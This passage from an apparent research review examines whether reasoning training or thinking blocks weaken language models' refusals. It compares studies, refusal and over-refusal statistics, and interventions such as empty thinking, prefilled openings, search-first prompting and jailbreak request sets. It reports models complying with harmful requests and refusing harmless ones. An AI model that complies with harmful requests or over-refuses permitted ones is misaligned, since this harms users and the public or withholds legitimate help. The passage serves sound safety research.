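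Another test is to remove the signal. If the old refusal has no effect once the model thinks first, removing it should make no difference to the answers that follow thinking. Yamaguchi and colleagues ran a similar test. They averaged the activations at the template tokens before the thinking, subtracted the average for prompts the model answered from the average for prompts it refused, and removed the resulting direction from the model's activations. Harmful compliance rose, which is some evidence against the idea that the old refusal has no effect at all. But the removal also affected the tokens of the thinking and the answer, so the result doesn't show that the signal at the end of the prompt was responsible.

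Supplying a fixed opening sentence is the weakest way to tell the three explanations apart. If the experimenter starts the answer with "I cannot", all three predict a refusal, since even the base models that Qi and colleagues tested usually went on to decline. Starting the thinking with a sentence that names the harm probably has the same problem. That test can show that the opening of the thinking controls the outcome, as Yamaguchi and colleagues found for some prompts, but not why the model refuses too little without a supplied opening.

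A more useful test would open the thinking block with neutral text. If distance from the prompt alone displaces the refusal, a paragraph of harmless filler should also lower the refusal rate. If only text that starts on the task lowers it, the content of the thinking matters more than its position, and the strict displacement explanation is wrong.

### Why no single test decides

Empty thinking is a problem because some developers train for it. After the reasoning RL, the Qwen3 developers fine-tuned their flagship models on a mix of examples with thinking and examples with an empty thinking block before a direct answer. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists coding, mathematics, translation, creative writing, role-playing and other tasks among the direct answers. It doesn't list refusals, but a later stage of RL rewarded responses that people prefer, among many other things.

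The smaller Qwen3 models learned from the flagship models to answer both with and without thinking. They first imitated answers the flagship models had written in each mode. They then wrote their own answers in either mode, and training moved their token probabilities toward those of a flagship model. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) likewise describes the smaller models as trained to respond directly after an empty thinking block.

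If a Qwen3 model refuses after empty thinking, the refusal may be an old one that survived or a new one that the model learned for this position. An eroded refusal that later training rebuilt would give the same result as a displaced one. The distilled R1 models seem less ambiguous, but some ambiguity may remain because DeepSeek observed that the R1 series produced empty blocks unprompted.

Qwen3 is a useful test subject because its prompts with thinking on and off differ only in the empty thinking block, as *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) shows. Even so, the results of such comparisons conflict. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports more harmful answers with thinking on at every size tested, while *SafeRBench* (2025) reports safer behavior with thinking on for mid-sized models. The sampling settings may also differ between the two modes. In their own evaluations,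 the Qwen3 developers used a temperature of 0.6 with thinking and 0.7 without, and they applied a penalty on repeated tokens much more widely without thinking. An experimenter who copies these settings changes the sampling as well as the thinking.

Erosion and displacement can also both occur. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chat model refuses 98% of harmful requests, and that after reasoning training it refuses 80% with empty thinking and 59% with ordinary thinking. One could attribute 18 points of the loss to erosion and the other 21 to displacement. But this split is valid only if the reasoning training contained no direct answers after an empty block. Otherwise the old refusal rate might have fallen to 50%, say, before separate training raised it to 80%, and the 18 points would understate the erosion.

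A cleaner experiment would start from a chat model with known safety tuning and train it only on harmless reasoning tasks, with no empty thinking blocks in the data. By measuring refusals and the internal signal before and after training, the experimenter could attribute any loss to the reasoning training or to the thinking block.

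## Has reinforcement learning on harmless tasks been shown to cause the loss?

Several groups have run experiments close to that cleaner one. They took chat models that already refused harmful requests, trained them with rewards for correct answers to harmless questions, and measured how they handled harmful requests before and after. The refusals mostly survived. The large losses reported in the literature come mainly from distillation.

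### Where each model started

In February 2025, Jiang and colleagues published the earliest broad comparison, with safety scores for twelve reasoning models. Two later studies compare models before and after reinforcement learning. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, studied rewards for correct mathematics and code. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, trained search agents, models that send queries to a search engine while they reason.

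| Model after training | Starting model | Safety-tuned start? | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | No record of it | Distillation | 36.4% safe |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | No | Distillation | 46.6% safe |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | No | Distillation | 50.5% safe |
| Two RL versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | No record of it | RL on mathematics | Harmful replies fell from 59.8% to 51.0% and 39.4% |
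| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Yes | Distillation | 55.3% safe |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Yes | Not specified | 97.1% safe |
| Sky-T1-32B-Flash | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Yes | Not specified | 51.4% safe |
| s1.1-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Yes | Fine-tuning on reasoning examples | Harmful replies rose from 9.8% to 44.1% |
| OpenThinker-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Yes | Fine-tuning on reasoning examples | Harmful replies rose from 9.8% to 25.0% |
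| 32B model by Cho and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Yes | RL on mathematics | Harmful replies rose from 9.8% to 13.8% |
| 7B model by Cho and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Yes | RL on mathematics | Harmful replies rose from 14.5% to 16.9% |
| CodeR1-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Yes | RL on code | Harmful replies rose from 14.5% to 15.2% |
| 7B search agent | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Yes | RL on search | Refusal score rose from 91.8 to 92.5 |
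| 3B search agent | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Yes | RL on search | Refusal score rose from 96.2 to 97.1 |

The "safe" figures come from Jiang and colleagues and cover the 310 requests in the StrongREJECT set. The shares of harmful replies combine the five request sets that Cho and colleagues used, weighted by the number of requests in each. The refusal scores come from Yang and colleagues and run from 0 to 100. Since the three groups used different requests and judges, only comparisons between figures from the same group are informative.

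Without a known safety-tuned start, the low scores of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B fit absence as easily as displacement.

### Early comparisons from a safety-tuned start

Jiang and colleagues compared the 70-billion-parameter distilled Llama with the chat model it started from. They collected both models' replies to StrongREJECT and to WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, and kept 350 pairs after filtering with a safety classifier. GPT-4o judged the chat model's reply safer in 45.7% of the pairs and the distilled model's reply safer in 32.3%. In a comparison with the Llama base model, it judged the distilled model safer 76.6% of the time.

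So distillation seems to have removed part of the safety tuning but left much of it. The size of the loss is uncertain because the 350 pairs were selected by the filter, not sampled from everything the two models wrote. The result is also about distillation, not reinforcement learning.

The other comparison sets QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the developers of Qwen, against Sky-T1-32B-Flash from a group called NovaSky-AI. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and both write long reasoning. On StrongREJECT, 97.1% of QwQ's outputs were safe and 51.4% of Sky-T1's. If a long stretch of reasoning were enough to displace a refusal, QwQ should have done badly too. (On WildJailbreak the gap was much smaller, 64.0% against 50.4%.)

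These two reasoning models had the same starting point but ended up 46 points apart, so something in the later training matters a great deal. The comparison doesn't show whether the different training routes caused the gap, because it gives only the starting model and the final scores. QwQ's developers may have added safety tuning after the reasoning training, and there is no score for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the same test.

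The models also refuse more often than these scores suggest, because Jiang and colleagues judged the reasoning together with the answer. In the R1 family, 22.4% of outputs on StrongREJECT had an unsafe thinking block but a safe answer.

### Rewards for correct mathematics and code

Cho and colleagues give both a theory and an experiment. In the theory, each output follows one of a finite number of token paths $r$. A path has a probability $g(r)$ of giving a correct answer and a probability $s(r)$ of being safe. Training maximizes the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model. The best possible model under this objective picks path $r$ with probability

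$$p^*(r) = \frac{p_{\text{start}}(r)\, e^{g(r)/\beta}}{\sum_{r'} p_{\text{start}}(r')\, e^{g(r')/\beta}}$$

which means that training only reweights the paths the starting model already had. Expected safety then changes by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\big(s,\ e^{g/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{g/\beta}\big]}$$

with both terms computed under the starting model. If successful paths are no safer and no less safe than the others, the covariance is zero and safety stays where it was.

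For a harmful request, the formula predicts no change, since $g$ is zero on every path. This doesn't guarantee that refusals stay the same, because the formula treats each prompt separately and leaves out the indirect effect that updates on mathematics problems can have on refusals through the shared weights.

Cho and colleagues also derive a worst-case bound, but it doesn't help much. They set $\beta$ to 0.001 for their larger model, so a path certain to succeed gets $e^{1000}$ times the weight of one certain to fail, which leaves the failing paths with almost no weight. The bound on the change in safety then becomes $\sqrt{1/q - 1}$, where $q$ is the share of successes at the start. When $q$ is below one half, the bound exceeds 1, the largest change in safety possible.

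A more useful experiment compared six models trained with reinforcement learning and two fine-tuned on reasoning examples, each with its own starting model. A classifier labeled the replies to 1,418 harmful requests as harmful or not. On average, the share of harmful replies fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.75 points after fine-tuning on reasoning examples.

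The average fall in harmful replies after reinforcement learning comes entirely from two of the six models, both trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That base model gave harmful replies to 59.8% of the requests before training, so it had few refusals to lose. A third model also started from a Qwen base model. The other three started from chat models, and all three got slightly worse, by 2.3 points on average.

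Most of the rise in the 32-billion-parameter model comes from one set of 1,000 requests from the BeaverTails collection, where harmful replies went from 9.9% to 15.7%. The standard errors are about one point, so this increase is unlikely to be due to chance. On the other four sets, the rate stayed the same or moved by two or three points in either direction. The phrase "maintains safety guardrails" in the paper's subtitle is a fair description of the 7-billion-parameter models but slightly overstates the result for the 32-billion-parameter model.

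Even the worst of these changes is small compared with those in the fine-tuned models. OpenThinker and s1.1, which started from the same Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, reached 27.5% and 50.3% on the BeaverTails requests.

The two kinds of training also differed in how much they changed the model. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 13.3%. Reinforcement learning raised this to 16.7%, which is one more problem out of thirty, while s1.1 reached 53.3% and OpenThinker 60.0%. Light training that barely improves mathematics would probably leave refusals intact whatever the method. The result would be more convincing if refusals had survived reinforcement learning that raised the score by forty points.

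Cho and colleagues also made every reply begin with "Let's think step by step", both before and after training, so even the starting model had a sentence where its refusal would normally begin. Keeping the opening the same is a reasonable way to check whether training wore the refusal down. It can't detect displacement, because any effect of the opening is present in both measurements. When they removed the sentence for the 32-billion-parameter model, the harmfulness scores changed, but they compared scores before and after training only with the sentence in place.

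### Why training on a model's own outputs does less damage

If the KL penalty doesn't protect refusals, the gap between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on examples may come from the source of the training text, as Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained four Llama and Qwen chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then tested each on tasks it had not been trained on, including two safety sets. Reinforcement learning matched or beat fine-tuning on most target tasks and caused no noticeable drop on the other tests, while fine-tuning caused large drops.

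Their explanation uses the two directions of KL divergence. Let $\pi^*$ be the ideal model for the new task and $\pi$ the model in training. Fine-tuning on examples minimizes $\text{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$, which is large wherever the ideal model would write something that $\pi$ finds improbable. The model has to shift probability to all such text from the text it already produced. Reinforcement learning minimizes $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which depends only on text that $\pi$ produces, so it can adjust one behavior without disturbing the rest.

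A small simulation illustrates this by representing the model as a curve with two humps, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the curve matched 90% of the new target, the first objective had reduced overlap with the old hump by 12 points, while the second had left the old hump nearly intact. With a single hump, the order reverses, and reinforcement learning causes slightly more forgetting (70 points against 64). The two-hump case is only an analogy for a language model, but it is the better one because a language model surely has more than one mode of behavior.

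When the researchers tested this directly by removing the KL penalty, results hardly changed, except for the Llama models trained on instruction following. Fine-tuning caused much less forgetting when they regenerated the examples from the current model at the start of each pass through the data. These results suggest that the theory of Cho and colleagues is right about reweighting but wrong about what protects refusals. However, *Retaining by Doing* reports forgetting as an average over all the other tasks, so stable scores in mathematics and general knowledge could mask a moderate loss of refusals.

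### When a search comes before the refusal

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 chat models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a 3-billion-parameter Llama on harmless trivia questions that often need several searches. A fully correct output in the right format earned a reward of 1. A wrong answer in the right format earned 0.3 if the search had found the correct one, and an output with no answer and no valid format earned nothing. They then gave the models 871 harmful instructions, and a judge model rated how firmly each output refused.

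Without intervention, the trained agents refused about as firmly as before. The scores in the table come from searches over a fixed copy of Wikipedia. With live web search, the scores fell slightly, from 95.8 to 91.1 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and from 98.8 to 97.2 for Llama. Qwen's agent typically declined, offered to explain something harmless instead, and searched for that.

Yang and colleagues next had the model run a search before it could begin to refuse. Qwen's refusal score dropped from 92.5 to between 71.5 and 79.4, depending on the variant, and Llama's from 97.1 to between 74.0 and 89.1. Scores also fell in larger models, with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen dropping from 96.0 to 80.8. The agents often issued further harmful queries, each more specific than the last.

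According to the abstract, reinforcement learning cut the safety of search queries by up to 68.6% relative to the starting models. That percentage matches a different comparison, the drop from 72.3 to 22.7 when the early search is added to the trained Qwen. The starting models also refuse less when a search comes first, with refusal scores of 75.3 for Qwen and 79.2 for Llama, well inside the range for the trained agents.

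So the drop in refusals seems to come mostly from the early search, not the training. Training did make the queries less safe. When a search came first, Qwen scored 37.0 for query safety before training and averaged about 30 across the four main variants after it. Llama went from 22.5 to about 17. These differences are rough because the conditions may not match exactly, but they are much smaller than 68.6%.

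This is probably the best support for displacement among the before-and-after studies. The refusal is intact when it can come first and weakens when something else takes its place, even in models that have had no reinforcement learning. But besides displacing the refusal, a search query that restates a harmful request is already a first step toward complying, and the results bring related material into the context. When a one-sentence refusal preceded the search, the trained Qwen's refusal score stayed at 92.5, but the safety score of its answers fell from 89.5 to 70.9, apparently because of what the search returned.

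Yang and colleagues found a direction in the model's activations that separates harmful from harmless queries. In Qwen, it was nearly at right angles to the direction associated with refusal. Over 200 training steps, the model's state at the start of a query moved about 2.5 times as far toward the harmful end as in the starting model. Penalizing this movement during training brought the safety scores back to roughly the starting model's level, without any harmful training examples. The model evidently represents what to search for separately from whether to refuse, and the reward changed the first more than the second.

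The two studies nearly agree on ordinary refusals, although one title says that such training maintains safety and the other that it misaligns the model. They differ in what they rewarded and what they measured. A correct mathematics answer has no counterpart in a harmful request, but a search agent is rewarded for queries that closely mirror the question, and the same habit turns a harmful request into a harmful query. In Cho and colleagues' terms, success and safety are then no longer independent. Unlike Cho and colleagues, Yang and colleagues also scored the queries separately and changed what came before the refusal.

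### The strongest evidence on the other side

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) reports much larger losses. On 313 StrongREJECT requests, the starting models complied less than 5% of the time, while the reasoning models made from them complied 60 to 95% of the time. Most of the reasoning models were trained on reasoning examples, but two, UniReason and Nvidia's Nemotron, had only reinforcement learning at the reasoning stage.

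Those two would be the clearest cases of reinforcement learning destroying refusals if each was trained directly from a safety-tuned model. They may not have been, because developers also apply reasoning RL to base models and distilled models. Yong and Bach also used a strict measure. They counted an answer as harmful if it scored 2 or more on a scale from 1 to 5, where Qi and colleagues counted only a 5, and they fixed the thinking at 500 tokens. Neither choice explains a rise from 5% to 60%, but both make the rates hard to compare with those of Cho and colleagues.

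Yong and Bach's most informative case is s1.1-7B, which has a clear training history: it is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning examples in science and puzzles. They extracted a direction for compliance from the starting model and measured both models' activations along it at the last token of the prompt, before any thinking. On harmful requests, the starting model's activations were far toward refusal, while those of s1.1-7B were far toward compliance.

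If displacement were the only cause, this signal should have survived, so here the fine-tuning appears to have eroded the refusal itself. Yong and Bach argue against simple forgetting because their reasoning models still labeled 95 to 99% of the requests as unsafe when asked. That shows the models could still recognize the harm, but it doesn't show that the old refusal was still there. Changed weights, a narrower range of sampled replies or a drift in style toward long worked solutions could instead be the cause, and none of the comparisons between finished models rules them out.

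### A survey of 32 models

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far, covering 32 open models from thirteen families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters. The study ran a safety classifier nine times on each output and took a vote. It counted an output as safe only if both the thinking and the answer were harmless.

Distillation was again followed by more unsafe outputs. A 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model produced unsafe outputs 7.9% of the time, and DeepSeek's distilled version 58.6%, on a set of harmful requests called AdvBench with text added to each request to encourage compliance. (Li and colleagues name Llama 3.1 as the starting model, while Jiang and colleagues list Llama 3.3, so the 7.9% may be for a closely related model rather than the starting model.) The Qwen3 family was an exception. In a similar test with a different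 set of requests, SorryBench, Qwen3-8B produced unsafe outputs 16.1% of the time and the version distilled from a later R1 only 9.0%.

Li and colleagues also compared chat and reasoning models that the same developer had trained separately from one base model. The reasoning models were generally more vulnerable to disguised requests and to text added to the prompt. In Mistral's Ministral 3 family, the chat version was consistently safer. These are not before-and-after comparisons, though, because neither model was trained from the other, and each may have had its own safety tuning.

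But the three safest models in the survey, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B, are all reasoning models. At least the two from OpenAI had safety tuning that used the thinking block, which may explain their rank better than reasoning itself. The ranking also favors models that can recover from a bad start, because it uses each model's worst result across several kinds of attack, including some that dictate how the output begins. Gemma-3-27B, which doesn't write a thinking block, still ranked in the top five.

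Four of the hybrid models can each answer with or without thinking, which allows a comparison using the same weights. On SorryBench without added text, 16.3% of their outputs were unsafe with thinking and 9.3% without. With thinking, only 10.8% of the answers themselves were unsafe, so most of the gap came from what the models wrote in the thinking block. Thinking raised the share of unsafe answers from 7.0% to 13.3% in Qwen3-32B but lowered it from 14.9% to 9.1% in GLM-4.5-Air.

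## Does refusal return when the thinking is switched off?

Testing one model with thinking on and off avoids the main weakness of the before-and-after studies, because the weights are the same in both runs. If the refusal rate changes, the cause must be the thinking text, unless the experimenter also changed the sampling settings. With ordinary thinking, the distilled R1 models produce unsafe outputs for between a third and four fifths of harmful requests, depending on the model and the requests, but most of them produce almost none when the thinking is empty.

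### Empty, short and forced-long thinking

Jiang and colleagues ran six distilled models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, under four conditions. In the first, the models thought as usual. In the second, the thinking block was empty. In the third, the experimenters wrote the thinking block as a single sentence to the effect that the model could answer without thinking much. In the fourth, they forced the model to keep thinking. Whenever it was about to write the closing tag, the software discarded the tag and could insert a word such as "Wait" instead, until it had done this ten times or the thinking had reached 10,000 tokens.

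The table gives the share of outputs that a safety classifier judged safe. The first figure in each cell is for the 310 StrongREJECT requests, and the second is for 250 disguised requests from WildJailbreak. The models always chose the most probable next token.

| Model | Ordinary thinking | Empty | Short | Forced-long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 19.2% / 48.8% | 95.2% / 92.8% | 71.2% / 68.4% | 31.0% / 61.2% |
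| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.4% / 49.6% | 99.7% / 89.2% | 94.2% / 64.0% | 42.2% / 52.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 46.6% / 48.8% | 99.7% / 96.8% | 98.1% / 70.8% | 61.3% / 52.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 42.8% / 54.8% | 99.7% / 97.6% | 99.4% / 81.2% | 73.2% / 57.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 50.5% / 57.2% | 99.7% / 98.8% | 99.7% / 92.4% | 76.4% / 58.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 55.3% / 67.2% | 99.7% / 98.8% | 99.7% / 94.8% | 86.9% / 73.6% |

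Empty thinking was the safest condition throughout, apart from two ties with short thinking. On StrongREJECT, five of the six models produced a single unsafe output in 310.

Some of this gain is automatic, because the classifier also read the thinking, and an empty thinking block can't contain anything harmful. But Jiang and colleagues also scored the two parts separately for the R1 family with ordinary thinking. There, 36.5% of the answers to StrongREJECT were unsafe, as were 43.0% of the answers to WildJailbreak. With empty thinking, the unsafe share averages about 1% and 4% across the six models. So most of the gain is in the answers themselves. (The separate scores include the full-size DeepSeek-R1, which is safer than most of the distilled models, so the real drop is probably a little larger.)

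"Safe" also covers more than "refused". The classifier can label a vague or confused answer "safe", which may matter for the smallest model. The classifier agreed with human labels on 88.2% of 272 outputs.

Empty thinking also made the outcome much more consistent. Jiang and colleagues sampled five outputs from the 8-billion-parameter Llama for each of 60 StrongREJECT requests. With ordinary thinking, 47.7% of the outputs were safe, but all five were safe for only 11 requests. If every output had the same 47.7% chance of being safe, all five would be expected to be safe for only one or two requests. So the outcome depended partly on the request and partly on what the model happened to write. With empty thinking, all five outputs were safe for 59 of the 60 requests.

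The short condition is close to the filler test that would separate position from content. It puts a sentence that leans slightly toward answering between the prompt and the answer. If position alone displaced the refusal, this should have lowered safety for every model. On StrongREJECT, the models with 14 billion parameters or more hardly changed, while the smallest model dropped from 95.2% to 71.2%. The sentence had a larger effect on the disguised requests, where the 7-billion-parameter Qwen fell from 89.2% to 64.0% and the 8-billion-parameter Llama from 96.8% to 70.8%. A few words where the refusal used to begin can therefore prevent it, but mainly when the model is small or the harm is hard to see.

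Forced-long thinking raised the safe share on StrongREJECT in every model, by 6 points in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and by 32 points in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. This is a problem for any explanation based only on length, because if more text before the answer meant fewer refusals, this condition should have had the lowest safe share. The gains on WildJailbreak were mostly small, between 2 and 6 points for five of the six models. With random sampling, the 14-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on two of the three WildJailbreak measures, each time by a single request out of 50.

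Jiang and colleagues suggest that the extra text gives the model a chance to reflect on what it has written. The inserted word could also be responsible. "Wait" usually introduces a doubt or a correction, so the experimenters may have been prompting the model to object up to ten times.

They also found that unsafe outputs tend to be longer than safe ones, which seems to suggest the opposite. But the extra length is probably a result of complying, not its cause, since harmful instructions take more words than a refusal.

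### The same result with another measure

Chen and colleagues compared three of the same models with thinking on and off. They counted the requests each model failed to refuse, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They added a third set of harmful requests, HarmBench, and also ran the models on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. Each cell below gives the figure with thinking on, then off.

| Model | StrongREJECT, not refused | WildJailbreak, not refused | HarmBench, not refused | AIME, correct |
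|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 70.9% → 3.1% | 79.6% → 24.8% | 68.8% → 11.2% | 50.0% → 19.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.3% → 3.6% | 71.1% → 27.0% | 65.0% → 10.2% | 40.0% → 14.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 53.7% → 0.5% | 66.8% → 14.5% | 49.0% → 4.0% | 56.7% → 21.1% |

The individual figures are uncertain because they depend on which model judges the replies. When Chen and colleagues checked possible judges against a majority vote of four models, about a quarter of the replies that GPT-4o-mini flagged as harmful were false alarms. Yet for the 8-billion-parameter Llama on StrongREJECT, GPT-4o-mini gave a rate of 32.3%, lower than the 52.9% from their main experiments, where DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge. That gap of about 20 points is large, but the drop appears in all nine comparisons and is always at least 28 points.

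Their abstract's claim that the loss of safety occurs "only after" thinking is enabled is too strong, because with thinking off, the models still failed to refuse between 14.5% and 27.0% of the disguised requests. The word "loss" also implies a comparison with the models before distillation, which this experiment did not make.

Mathematics scores fell by more than half, so switching the thinking off isn't a practical way to make these models safe. Chen and colleagues instead treat it as a source of training signals.

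They also capped the thinking at lengths from 1,024 tokens down to single digits. On StrongREJECT, harmful compliance fell fairly steadily as the cap got tighter. On WildJailbreak, it stayed high from 1,024 tokens down to 32 and fell sharply only when almost no thinking was left.

A cap of 32 tokens leaves room for little more than an opening such as "Okay, so I need to figure out how to" and a restatement of the request. That seems enough to prevent most of the refusals that empty thinking would produce for disguised requests, but for openly harmful ones, thinking beyond the first 32 tokens also matters. Position alone does not easily explain the steady decline on StrongREJECT, because a cap of 100 tokens displaces the answer from the start of the reply just as surely as a cap of 1,000.

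### Refusals the starting model never had

For most of the models, the return of an old refusal can't explain these results. With empty thinking, the 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama scored 99.7% on StrongREJECT even though it started from a base model. The 70-billion-parameter Llama, which started from a safety-tuned chat model, got the same score.

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen is a similar case. Its starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gave harmful replies to 59.8% of the requests Cho and colleagues used. The requests and judges differed, but that can hardly explain the gap between 59.8% and one unsafe output in 310.

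These models must have learned to refuse during distillation, so the simplest version of the absence explanation is wrong for the finished models.

A weaker form of displacement remains. A refusal that a model has learned for direct answers doesn't carry over well to answers that follow thinking, even when the model learned both kinds of answer in the same round of training. This claim is about how habits generalize across positions in the text, and it doesn't require any safety tuning before the reasoning training.

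The 70-billion-parameter Llama is the only one of the six models that could have kept refusals from before distillation. But distillation produced an equally high score in a model that had no earlier refusals to keep, so although this test looked like the best one for finding displacement, it is nearly useless for telling which of the larger model's refusals are old.

The experiment is still good evidence about causes, because the experimenters changed only the contents of the thinking block within each model, and most of the unsafe answers disappeared. Ordinary thinking prevents the refusals, wherever they come from.

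### Adding harmless requests

Neither of these comparisons shows how empty thinking affects responses to harmless requests. The distilled models still solved some competition problems with thinking off, so they don't refuse everything. But over-refusal mostly happens when a harmless request sounds dangerous, and math problems don't sound dangerous.

Ri and colleagues tested four open reasoning models on both harmful and harmless requests. The models were Qwen3-8B, the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo-3-7B-Think, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Of the 2,500 harmful requests, 2,000 come from WildJailbreak and 500 make up FORTRESS, a set that experts wrote to test national-security and public-safety risks. The 2,885 harmless requests come from three collections (OR-Bench-Hard, FalseReject and CoCoNot), and most were chosen because they resemble harmful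 ones. Ri and colleagues preferred hard sets because the models with stronger safety tuning already do well on most of the standard ones, which leaves little room to measure a change.

Ri and colleagues ran four safety classifiers on each final answer, without the thinking, and counted the answer as a refusal if at least three classifiers labeled it as one. A tie counted as compliance. Because the classifiers weren't given the thinking block, harmful text in it couldn't affect the label, which avoids the automatic gain in Jiang and colleagues' results. Using four classifiers also reduces the dependence on any single one.

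For each request, they drew 32 outputs with thinking and 32 without. They labeled the request "refusal" in a condition if more than half of its outputs there were refusals, and "compliance" otherwise. They then checked how often turning thinking on changed the label.

Between 70% and 97% of the requests kept their label, depending on the model and the pool. No model improved on both pools. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo and Phi tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both.

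The majority rule can hide real changes. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in 15 of 32 outputs without thinking and in 1 of 32 with it is labeled "compliance" both times, although its refusal rate has fallen from 47% to 3%. Ri and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with two more lenient measures. One counts any shift in the refusal rate, and the other averages the size of the shifts. The overall pattern was the same, though Phi was a mild exception.

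A simple way to see what "improving on both" requires is to look at the gap between two refusal rates:

$$J = P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{harmful request}) - P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{harmless request})$$

A model that refused at random would have a $J$ of 0, and a perfect one would have a $J$ of 1. For example, a hypothetical model might refuse 80% of harmful requests and 50% of harmless ones without thinking, and 60% and 30% with it. $J$ is 0.30 in both cases, because the model has become more willing to answer in general but still tells the two kinds of request apart as well as before. Its harmful compliance rate alone would suggest a serious loss of safety, since it doubles from 20% to 40%.

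Even with ordinary thinking, the models don't separate the two kinds very well on these difficult pools. The table shows their error rates in this setting, averaged over the votes of the four classifiers, and the resulting value of $J$.

| Model | Harmful compliance rate | Over-refusal rate | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% | 0.07 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 21.2% | 0.08 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 38.5% | 0.14 |
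| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 44.9% | 0.29 |

Qwen3-8B's general readiness to answer accounts for much of its gap from Phi in the first column, where it looks by far the least safe. The two models differ much less in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Similarly, a general shift toward refusal could account for much of the drop in harmful compliance when the distilled R1 models are given empty thinking. The drop is so large that this shift seems unlikely to explain all of it, but only a matching set of harmless requests could show how much it explains.

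GPT-OSS-20B is the model for which displacement predicts no loss of refusals. It learned to refuse by using the thinking block, and an empty block removes the thinking it relies on. Its result fits the prediction but could also have a simpler cause, since an empty block may be unusual text for a model that normally thinks first.

Ri and colleagues also varied the amount of thinking by cutting each thinking text at a fraction of its natural length and making the model answer from there. In most models, compliance in both pools rose with longer thinking, but in GPT-OSS-20B it fell. These results agree with the capped runs of Chen and colleagues and extend them to harmless requests.

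Ri and colleagues then forced the models to think past their natural stopping point, which changed little. In the earlier work by Jiang and colleagues, forced-long thinking had raised the largest model's StrongREJECT score by 32 points. Jiang and colleagues inserted the word "Wait" to prolong the thinking, while Ri and colleagues only blocked the closing tag and let the model choose among the remaining tokens. The inserted "Wait" is therefore a likely cause of the earlier gain. However, the models and requests also differed, and running both methods on the same model would settle the question.

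How far do the two sets of results really conflict? WildJailbreak supplies four fifths of the harmful requests that Ri and colleagues used. On that set, empty thinking cut the distilled models' unsafe answers by roughly 39 points. The largest change Ri and colleagues found in any pool was 30% of requests, and the smallest was 3%. So the effect of thinking seems to vary a great deal between models, with the distilled R1 models near the upper end. Their results shouldn't stand for reasoning models in general. (All of these are open models, where an outside experimenter can edit the thinking block. Ri and colleagues note that much larger models might behave differently.)

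### Thinking and model size in the Qwen3 family

*SafeRBench* compared Qwen3 models of several sizes with thinking on and off. It used 1,128 harmful requests, spread evenly over six kinds of harm and three levels of severity. The study measured how many answers contained no stock refusal phrase. A language model also scored each answer from 0 to 3 on how harmful it was and on how easily someone could carry it out.

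The effect of thinking changed direction with model size. Thinking made the answers riskier in the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and in the largest, with 235 billion. At the middle sizes, it made the answers less harmful and harder to act on, and the models refused more often. *SafeRBench* attributes the largest model's result to an "always-help" tendency, in which the model treats a malicious goal as a legitimate premise and works out how to reach it.

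There is only one model of that size, so the reversal at the top of the size range may reflect something particular to its training. With thinking on, 79.6% of its answers lacked a refusal phrase, compared with 46.2% for the 32-billion-parameter model and 29.5% for a 30-billion-parameter one. The trend is also uneven in the middle of the range, where the 4-billion-parameter model refused more often than the 8-billion-parameter one.

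Refusal phrases are also a poor measure of safety. Qwen3-8B used none in 70.2% of its answers, but its average harm score was only about 10% of the maximum, so many of these answers must have steered the user toward something harmless. Jiang and colleagues found that phrase matching agreed with human labels on only 70.2% of reasoning models' outputs. The two scores from the language model are more informative, and they moved in the same direction as the refusals.

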